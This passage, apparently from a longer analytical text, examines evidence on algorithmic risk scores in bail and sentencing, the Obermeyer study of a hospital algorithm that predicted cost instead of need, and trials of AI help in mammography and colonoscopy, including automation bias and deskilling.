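Kleinberg and colleagues also worried that judges might have aims the model was never given. A judge may release a mother who is quite likely to miss court, because jail would put her children into care. This would count as a prediction mistake in the simulation, even though the judge predicted the risk correctly and released her for the children's sake. A badly chosen objective can do a lot of harm, as later became clear with a hospital programme that predicted cost instead of need.

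The researchers checked the aims they could measure. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court also reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and the model could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. These results make it less likely that the judges were secretly accepting more missed court dates in return for safety or racial equality. The researchers couldn't run a similar check for the children, because the records had no information about them.

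A model that jails fewer minority defendants than judges do may still treat them unfairly. Later estimates from New York City indicate that a sophisticated model discriminated against Black defendants, in the sense that it gave them worse recommendations than it gave white defendants who would have behaved equally well, even though its data did not include race or ethnicity.

Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, took a more cautious approach to the same 758,027 decisions. He looked for judges whose choices could not be explained by accurate predictions combined with any of a range of possible aims. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. The article also says that algorithms would be 20% more accurate than judges, but this does not follow, because the share of judges who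 make mistakes does not measure how much accuracy would improve. Rambachan stresses that replacing judges might not be an improvement, depending on what the justice system is for. A companion report, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), describes the task as enormously difficult for anybody, because people handle probabilities badly.

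### Judges with scores in front of them

Courts that use such predictions nearly always leave the decision to a judge, so the gain depends on what judges do with the score. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. Under the version introduced in March 2011, officials answered a short list of questions about each defendant and added up the points. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. In June 2011 a new policy required judges to consider the score and recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

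Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, found in 2018 that Kentucky's judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that they gradually returned to their old habits within a few years. In a brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky or Virginia, and wide differences between judges.

Albright used the Kentucky policy to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of a recommendation. The state calculated the scores the same way before and after June 2011, and high-risk defendants never received the lenient recommendation, so they served as a comparison group. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores. Albright estimated that judges were already using the scores in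 about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright concluded that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

These findings are compatible with Stevenson's, because dropping money bail frees only the people who could not have paid it. A further check covered people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

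Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone against a recommendation takes all the blame if that person commits a crime, while a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. In the current abstract, on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright says a little more generally that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions". If this is right, the policy made judges more lenient by making them less accountable. It may also have corrected a bias in how the public holds judges to account. The public can see when a released defendant commits a crime but not when a jailed one would have been harmless, so a judge who worries about criticism has a reason to jail too many people.

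Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing, where the aims are broader than in bail. An early version of Stevenson and Doleac's research found that people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones, but that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The final version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Judges had systematically departed from the recommendations in ways that suggested they had other objectives. The clearest example was age. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but many judges consider the young less blameworthy and treat them more leniently. A simulation that measured only reoffending would count this leniency as poor prediction.

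### When judges overrule the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a checklist that adds up whole-number weights for nine risk factors. Staff calculated the score in every case but showed it to the judge only in a randomly chosen half. Across nearly 1,900 cases, seeing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, an analysis of the trial first circulated by members of the team in 2024, found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. It also found that the score alone would have done worse than the judge, as would a large language model.

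*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the judges. This larger study examined a different place, a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges often overrode the algorithm's recommendation. It compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants, so that lenient judges would not look inaccurate merely for releasing more people.

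The study also had to estimate how defendants held in jail would have behaved if released, and it did so from the trend across judges. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 10% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 11%. Extending the line suggests 12% if everyone were released. The estimate is good only if the trend continues, and several ways of extending it gave similar results.

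On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same main results in the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*, and add that the overrides of the judges who beat the algorithm were also fairer.

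The better judges had similar politics and experience to the rest, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They used the recorded facts in much the same way as the other judges but differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more on race and other demographic facts. Weaker judges also became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

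The two studies measured accuracy differently and covered different courts, judges and scores, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that no general claim about whether judges beat algorithms is likely to hold. The field studies do not test the New York model directly, since Kentucky and Dane County used short checklists instead of boosted trees. But they show that a simulation without judges is a poor guide to what happens when judges still make the decisions.

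Public pressure does not seem to help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Elections are a forum in Bovens's sense, since voters can assess and remove a judge, but in this case they mostly changed how cautious the judges looked.

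### What Eric Loomis could not inspect

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

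Loomis could see his scores and check the answers and public records used to produce them, but not how the program weighted those facts, because its maker, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. He argued that this secrecy violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. He also objected to being scored by how groups of other people had behaved, and to the program's use of his sex.

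The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the defendant's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016), but it limited how judges may use risk scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, may not treat them as the deciding factor, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report must also warn the judge that the weights given to different factors are secret, that the scores describe groups and cannot identify a high-risk individual, that some studies have raised concerns about minority offenders, and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

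The conditions are hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use a score to assess whether an offender could live safely in the community under supervision, and someone who cannot will usually go to prison. A judge can also write down independent reasons after the score has influenced the decision. Most importantly, the court admitted that the weights were secret but did not require anyone to reveal them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court did not understand how COMPAS worked. The lawyers on both sides had been unable to explain it, and the court had refused the company's request to submit a brief.

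### Two facts against 137

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, reports that COMPAS, whose formula is secret, predicted rearrest no better than a simple formula that a defendant could inspect. This weakens one argument a company could make for secrecy, that its hidden formula is more accurate. The study used records from Broward County, Florida, where about 45% of defendants were arrested again within two years. COMPAS, which draws on up to 137 facts about a person, was right about 65% of the time, while a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. Groups of people recruited online read short descriptions of 1,000 of the defendants, and their majority votes were also right 67% of the time.

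The result for untrained people is weaker than it looks. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues replied in 2020 that the volunteers had learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges never do. Without that feedback, and with more realistic information, people did worse than statistical models. This objection doesn't affect the formula with two facts or the list of rules that Rudin uses as an example. That list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same records. It predicts an arrest if the person has more than three previous offences, is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences.

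Simple rules also work for bail decisions. *Psychological AI* describes a method called select-regress-and-round. A program selects a few useful facts, fits a weight to each, and rounds the weights to small whole numbers that a judge can add up in their head. Rounding loses precision, but much of that precision reflects accidents in the data. Jongbin Jung and colleagues tested such rules in 22 fields and found that the rules rivalled complex models and that their bail rule substantially outperformed judges.

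New York later adopted a readable tool, which scores defendants out of 25 using eight weighted factors, according to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*. Its creators published projections that it would recommend release without conditions for 86.7% of Black defendants, 89.7% of Hispanic defendants and 90.7% of white defendants. Loomis had no comparable figures for COMPAS in Wisconsin.

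On this evidence, the secrecy of COMPAS gave courts and defendants no extra accuracy, though it did protect Northpointe's product. The comparison covers only one county and counts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. But a company that wants to keep its weights secret should have to show that they predict more accurately than two facts any court clerk can look up.

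### Is it a double standard?

A judge's brain is much more complicated than COMPAS, but nobody asks to inspect it. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argue from this that it would be a double standard to demand the inner workings of a machine. A judge explains a decision by giving reasons, such as the seriousness of the charge. She couldn't describe the process in her brain that produced it, because psychologists have found that people often misreport the causes of their own choices. Courts accept her reasons anyway, and Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an explanation in terms of reasons should be enough for both judges and machines.

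This is a good reply to people who want every parameter explained. It is a much weaker defense of COMPAS, because Loomis wanted to know only which facts counted and by how much. A judge who refused to say that about her own decision would risk having a higher court overturn it.

A defendant's lawyer can question a judge, correct her factual errors and appeal to another court, and voters or a disciplinary body can remove her. None of these safeguards requires examining her brain. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan made a similar point about institutions in general. But the safeguards are weak in bail hearings. A hearing that lasts a few minutes leaves little time for questions, and a person who wins an appeal after three weeks in jail may already have lost a job.

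Programs can also be tested in a way that judges can't, an advantage that Zerilli's critics tend to overlook. Anyone with access to a program can rerun it with one fact changed, for instance with the defendant five years older, and see whether the score changes. A judge asked to do the same would remember the first hearing. This would make a prediction rule easier to question than a person, but only if its owner lets outsiders run it.

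### A human in charge

Governments often answer doubts about an algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision, as the Wisconsin court did. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. Some defer to the algorithm when they should not (automation bias), and others overrule it when it is right. Green also found that the promise of oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable, so agencies adopt them without fixing them, and blame for errors shifts from the people who built and bought the tools to the officials who use them.

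The bail studies support Green's first point, although deference was not the main problem there. A study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that judges differ widely in how far they follow such tools and treat different types of defendants inconsistently, partly because of how their courts are organised. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges who exercised independent judgement did so badly. But the best 10% of judges there did what oversight policies are meant to achieve, which counts against Green's argument. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight suits every judge, but a rule that let only some judges depart from the score would be awkward to explain to defendants.

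A defendant can argue with a judge, even one who never improves on the algorithm. This is useful, but less valuable than it seems if the judge cannot explain the score that influenced her. Loomis could ask his judge for reasons and appeal, but after doing both he still did not know how COMPAS had weighted his record.

Green wants to move the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify the choice and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would be slower than buying a tool and adding a warning. It would also force somebody to say beforehand how many missed court dates are worth one person's freedom, a judgment that is not part of the score but is implicit in the cut-off between "moderate" and "high".

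Lawmakers can partly decide who waits for trial in jail without predicting anything. In April 2019 New York's legislature barred judges from setting bail for almost all misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies and required them to release those defendants. It later reversed some of the changes. The researchers building New York City's new tool had to check whether their scores still worked under the new law.

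## A hospital programme that predicted cost instead of need

The bail researchers knew what to predict because New York law allowed judges to consider only the risk of missing court. Health systems have no such rule for identifying their neediest patients. No single measure captures every aspect of illness, so anyone who builds a prediction rule has to choose a proxy. The makers of one widely used American algorithm chose the patient's medical costs in the coming year, and as a result healthier white patients received similar scores to sicker Black patients.

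### The same score, a different state of health

Hospitals used the scores to fill "high-risk care management" programmes, which assign dedicated nurses to people with complicated illnesses and give them extra appointments with their regular doctors. Places are expensive, so hospitals rely on commercial software to find the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such software to about 200 million Americans a year.

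In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the scores of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3% of scores for enrolment. It referred the rest of the top 45% to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Medical measurements also showed that, among patients with equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure and worse diabetes. The researchers calculated from earlier studies that the difference in diabetes alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

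Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how this affected places on the programme. They repeatedly swapped a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure depends partly on hindsight, because the swaps used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict. When the researchers fitted a model to predict chronic conditions in advance, 26.7% of the patients in its top 3% were Black. This lower figure is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve, but the paper's abstract gives only the higher one.

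### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a manager who compared the scores with the bills would have found little wrong. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

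But a bill measures the care a person receives, which may be less than the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, child care and time off work, and that some Black patients distrust doctors or receive worse treatment from them. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to other doctors.

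An invented example shows how this skews the results of a program that predicts cost. Suppose patients with easy access to care cost $2,000 a year for each chronic condition, and those with difficult access cost $1,200. Four patients from these groups are candidates for two places.

| Patient (invented) | Access to care | Chronic conditions | Cost next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 5 | $10,000 |
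| B | Easy | 4 | $8,000 |
| C | Difficult | 6 | $7,200 |
| D | Difficult | 3 | $3,600 |

A program that predicted every cost to the dollar would choose A and B and leave out C, the sickest of the four. A less accurate program might choose C by mistake. More records, more facts about each patient or a search through more rules could only bring the predictions closer to the costs in the table.

The usual safeguards would not have caught the problem either. Testing on held-back records would have missed it because they contain the same kind of bills as the records used for fitting. A readable model would have helped less than it did with pneumonia, where doctors noticed that the asthma term had the wrong sign. In a model of cost, every term could have the right sign, so a reader would have had to question the choice to predict cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*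 adds that cost would have passed conventional validity tests, because it is reliable and well measured.

### Changing only the objective

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the objective directly. They fitted three models to the same patients' records using the same method, again without race, and changed only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, in records that were not used for fitting. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

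| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models selected patients who were much sicker and more expensive than average, so each could save a hospital a good deal of work compared with choosing at random. The Black share of the selected group nearly doubled between the first model and the third, but a developer who looked only at predictive performance might have thought the choice of model unimportant.

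The model that predicted total cost outperformed the others only at predicting total cost. If the programme is meant for sick people, that model was both unfair to Black patients and inefficient, because it found fewer of the chronic conditions that the programme exists to manage. Switching to the third model would have made a hospital's programme fairer and more efficient.

Chronic conditions are still a proxy for need, because the sickest patients are not necessarily those whom an extra nurse can help most. Finding out who benefits would take an experiment. Diagnoses also depend on seeing a doctor. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted strokes, because they were signs that a person used a lot of health care. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may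 have unrecorded illnesses, so even a model that predicts recorded illness could rank that person too low.

### What the doctors did with the scores

Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they could have corrected for bias in the scores. Of the enrolled patients, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but their statistical test gives a p-value of 0.83, so the difference could easily be chance. If the hospital had enrolled the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of score, 26.9% would have been Black.

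The enrolled patients were also no sicker than patients picked at random with the same scores would have been. This does not prove that the doctors chose badly, because enrolment depended partly on administrative rules, such as whether a patient lived in a nursing home, and doctors may have considered who was likely to take part. The records don't show the doctors' reasons. As with the bail judges, though, having a person in the process did little to correct the score.

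### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described this sort of mistake nearly sixty years earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned people who set a machine going to make sure that its purpose was "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because it makes more bottles than he can sell. He also retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation when machinery kills his son.

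Wiener was writing about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in, a condition that people who quote him tend to leave out. The hospital's algorithm did not meet that condition, because it produced scores once per enrolment period and the hospital could have stopped using them.

The same article's comparison with ataxia fits the hospital better. Wiener describes a patient whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they send back no information about the body's position. Similarly, the power to change a machine's course is useless to people who don't know that it needs changing. Hospitals could not easily tell that the programme needed changing. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

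The people included in Wiener's "we" may also want different things. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, because hospitals run these programmes partly to save money. But even for an insurer that wanted to predict cost, total cost was a doubtful objective. The programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on regular doctors and help at home. An insurer that wanted to save money would have done better to predict avoidable costs, and the second model in the table found more of those than the first.

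### The case for writing the objective down

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) takes a more hopeful view of the importance of the objective. It argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, because somebody has to specify what the program should predict. The article appeared eight months before the hospital study, and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both.

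The argument depends on separating the search for a prediction rule from the rule itself. People choose what the search should predict, which facts it may use and which records it learns from, and the rule follows mechanically from those choices. An investigator who finds a gap between two groups can therefore examine the choices one at a time. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police force that hires with an algorithm. If its staff tell the program to predict arrests, the force will fill up with officers who make arrests rather than those who get on well with the neighbourhood, but anyone who can see that arrests were the objective can object to that choice.

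A hiring manager may say only that she wants good workers. She may not know what influenced her, since recruiters in an eye-tracking study cited in the article spent an average of six seconds on each CV. Like a judge, she also cannot reliably repeat a decision with one fact changed, which a program can do.

The hospital study supports this contrast. It traced the algorithm's bias to one choice and measured the effect of changing it, but for the doctors it could report only whom they enrolled. Kleinberg and colleagues also expected algorithms to quantify conflicts between aims, and the three models did so. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost reduces the top group's share of costs by about a quarter and raises its share of chronic conditions by about two-fifths. Nobody could have obtained such figures from the doctors, and a hospital board can use them to discuss the choice,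 vote on it and defend its vote.

But somebody had already written this objective into the software, and the actuaries used cost as the standard in their evaluation. The harm became visible only when researchers compared the scores with patients' health, group by group. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits they describe will not arise automatically. They say that without rules requiring companies to store their data and open it to examination, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

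### Who gets to look

The hospital study required access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, its objective, and the patients' race and later health and costs. Outsiders seldom have all of these. Companies usually treat such algorithms as their property, so researchers tend to test them from outside, which can reveal a disparity but rarely its cause.

Obermeyer and colleagues got their data through the hospital. They signed no confidentiality agreement and had no contact with the developer until they had finished. This route is useful for other researchers because a customer may agree to an inspection that a seller would refuse. They published their code, but for privacy reasons they shared an artificial dataset instead of the real one. Another team can therefore check the method but needs real patients' records to check the result.

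The developer had left race out of the algorithm, perhaps thinking this would make it fair, but the researchers needed race to find the bias. Kleinberg and colleagues would sometimes let the algorithm itself use race. If teachers write weaker recommendations for Black pupils than they deserve, a program that predicts college grades can correct for this only if its data include each pupil's race. But adding race helps only when the program predicts the right outcome, and the hospital's program predicted cost instead of need. Its scores already predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so adding race would have barely changed them.

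Obermeyer and colleagues remark that many people do not know that health care uses such algorithms. Patients who had never heard of the score could not ask why theirs was low or complain about it.

### The developer's response and later checks

When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a new objective that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and fitting procedure. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Because only the objective had changed, this is strong evidence that the fault lay there.

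When the study was published, the new version was still an experiment. Obermeyer and colleagues were setting up an unpaid collaboration with the developer that aimed to include the improvements in a future version. They had questioned the company and published a judgement, but they could not make it change anything, so the repair depended on its goodwill.

NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that the researchers also offered free help to anyone who wanted to remove bias from a health care algorithm. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a later set of slides on the work, states that the team found bias "almost everywhere we looked", including in disease prediction and operational decisions. That isn't a measured rate, and organisations that ask for such help may not be typical, but it suggests that the cost algorithm was not an isolated case.

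In 2020 Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. That description best fits algorithms that use race as an input, such as a standard formula for kidney function. The formula included an adjustment that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of otherwise similar white patients, which could delay a transplant. Officials can find a formula like that by looking for race among the inputs, but they would not find the cost algorithm that way because it did not use race.

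Routine checks for bias are still hard to specify. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, which examines a different kind of hospital model, says that researchers have no agreed quantitative method for testing whether algorithms already in use will widen health disparities. The bias checklist includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. That is the right question, but the makers of the cost algorithm could have answered yes in good faith, because sicker people cost more on average.

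In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) propose drawing a diagram of what causes what before fitting a model, which would make the question harder to overlook. The diagram would have arrows to cost from both illness and access to care, and a developer would have to explain why access could be ignored. Kusner and Loftus admit that different diagrams can fit the same data equally well, so the records alone will not show which is right. They want modellers to work with social scientists and with the people whom the algorithm will affect, who may know why someone with six chronic conditions has cost so little to treat.

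## Reading mammograms and colonoscopies with machine help

The hospital programme failed patients because its makers chose a poor proxy. Breast screening has a clearer objective, to find cancers early, and the cancers that doctors miss usually come to light later. A doctor also still looks at every image. In traditional screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, but radiologists with this training are in short supply, according to Lund University, which took part in the first randomised trial of machine help in a breast screening programme.

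### The Swedish trial

That trial was Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's public screening programme to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without help. In the other group, a neural network called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also marked suspicious areas on the image.

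The trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), adds interval cancers, the outcome that takes longest to measure. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. The first row of the table comes from an earlier analysis of the trial, which the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises.

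| Outcome | With the program | Two radiologists alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In both groups, about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, to about 1,120 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000.

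The trial does not prove that the program reduced interval cancers. The rates amount to roughly 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Under the trial's protocol, the new method would count as no worse than the old one if the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. That margin corresponds to about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. The protocol states it unusually plainly, so anyone who thinks that is too many can object to the number.

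The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the first two rows of the table add up to 8.0 per 1,000 women with the program and 6.8 without it. Screening with the program found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, yet interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Many of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found in a later round or never, and treating a cancer that would never have caused trouble harms the patient. The position paper reports that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but settling it will take longer follow-up.

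### Trusting the result without understanding the program

The MASAI trial could test whether Transpara helped without anyone knowing why it gave a particular mammogram a 7. Random assignment makes two large groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, so a difference too large for chance must come from how radiologists read the images. Follow-up provides an independent check. If a woman finds a lump a year after an all-clear and it proves to be cancer, the case counts against the program, whatever score it gave her. Nobody tested the pneumonia network this way on the decision it was meant to guide. MASAI also tested the program together with the radiologists who used it, which the simulation of New York's judges could not do.

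But the trial tested only version 1.7 of the program, with a cut-off at 10. The study of different versions compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. Under MASAI's rule, the older version would therefore have sent about 13% of those cancers to a single reader. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that installs an update is using a slightly different program from the one the trial tested, and its staff can't tell what has changed by inspecting the network.

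### Radiologists who received wrong answers

A radiologist reading with the program is supposed to catch its mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence should overrule it, makes this harder. To measure this bias, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing what a breast image shows. The radiologists believed that an AI system had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

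Radiologists at all three levels of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the inexperienced, 25% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the very experienced. The very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). There were only five of them, so their figure is the least certain.

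A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have got 28 of the last 40 mammograms right, or 70%. By a rough calculation from these percentages, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced about 71%. The inexperienced rejected some good suggestions and accepted some bad ones, and even the very experienced were barely more accurate than the system alone.

The experiment did not measure how the same radiologists would have done on the 12 mammograms without any suggestion. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues made such a comparison in July 2026, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports. Ten readers judged 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial program. On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed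 that they also looked at these images a little less closely. But they correctly judged healthy breasts that the program had wrongly marked to be clear more often with the program than without it.

Both experiments used far more machine errors than a radiologist would meet in practice, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Their findings are still compatible with MASAI's good results. Suppose a program marks 90 of 100 cancers. Radiologists working alone find 67 of those 90 and 7 of the other 10. With the program, they find 77 of the 90 but only 4 of the other 10. The total rises from 74 to 81, but three women whose cancers radiologists working alone would have caught are given the all-clear. A trial that reports totals will correctly record a gain without identifying those three women.

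### Polish doctors with the program switched off

Doctors who rely on a program for months might also get worse at working without it (deskilling). The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection programs mark possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7% with such programs and 36.7% without.

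Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI program in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. They compared colonoscopies done without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the program. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

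Before they had the program, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the program's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with the program, and in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found less. He also doubted that people with nearly 28 years' experience could lose a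 skill in three months, as opposed to changing their habits. The later group of patients had more men and was slightly younger, and adjustment deals only with recorded differences. Zhou points out that the study does not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of the looking.

The result is harder to interpret because the Polish centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the program on, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. That is less than the doctors had found without it a few months earlier. If the program helped as much as it did in the randomised trials, something else was lowering detection both with and without it. Over-reliance could have done so, but so could the heavier schedule or a different mix of patients.

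### Replies and later studies

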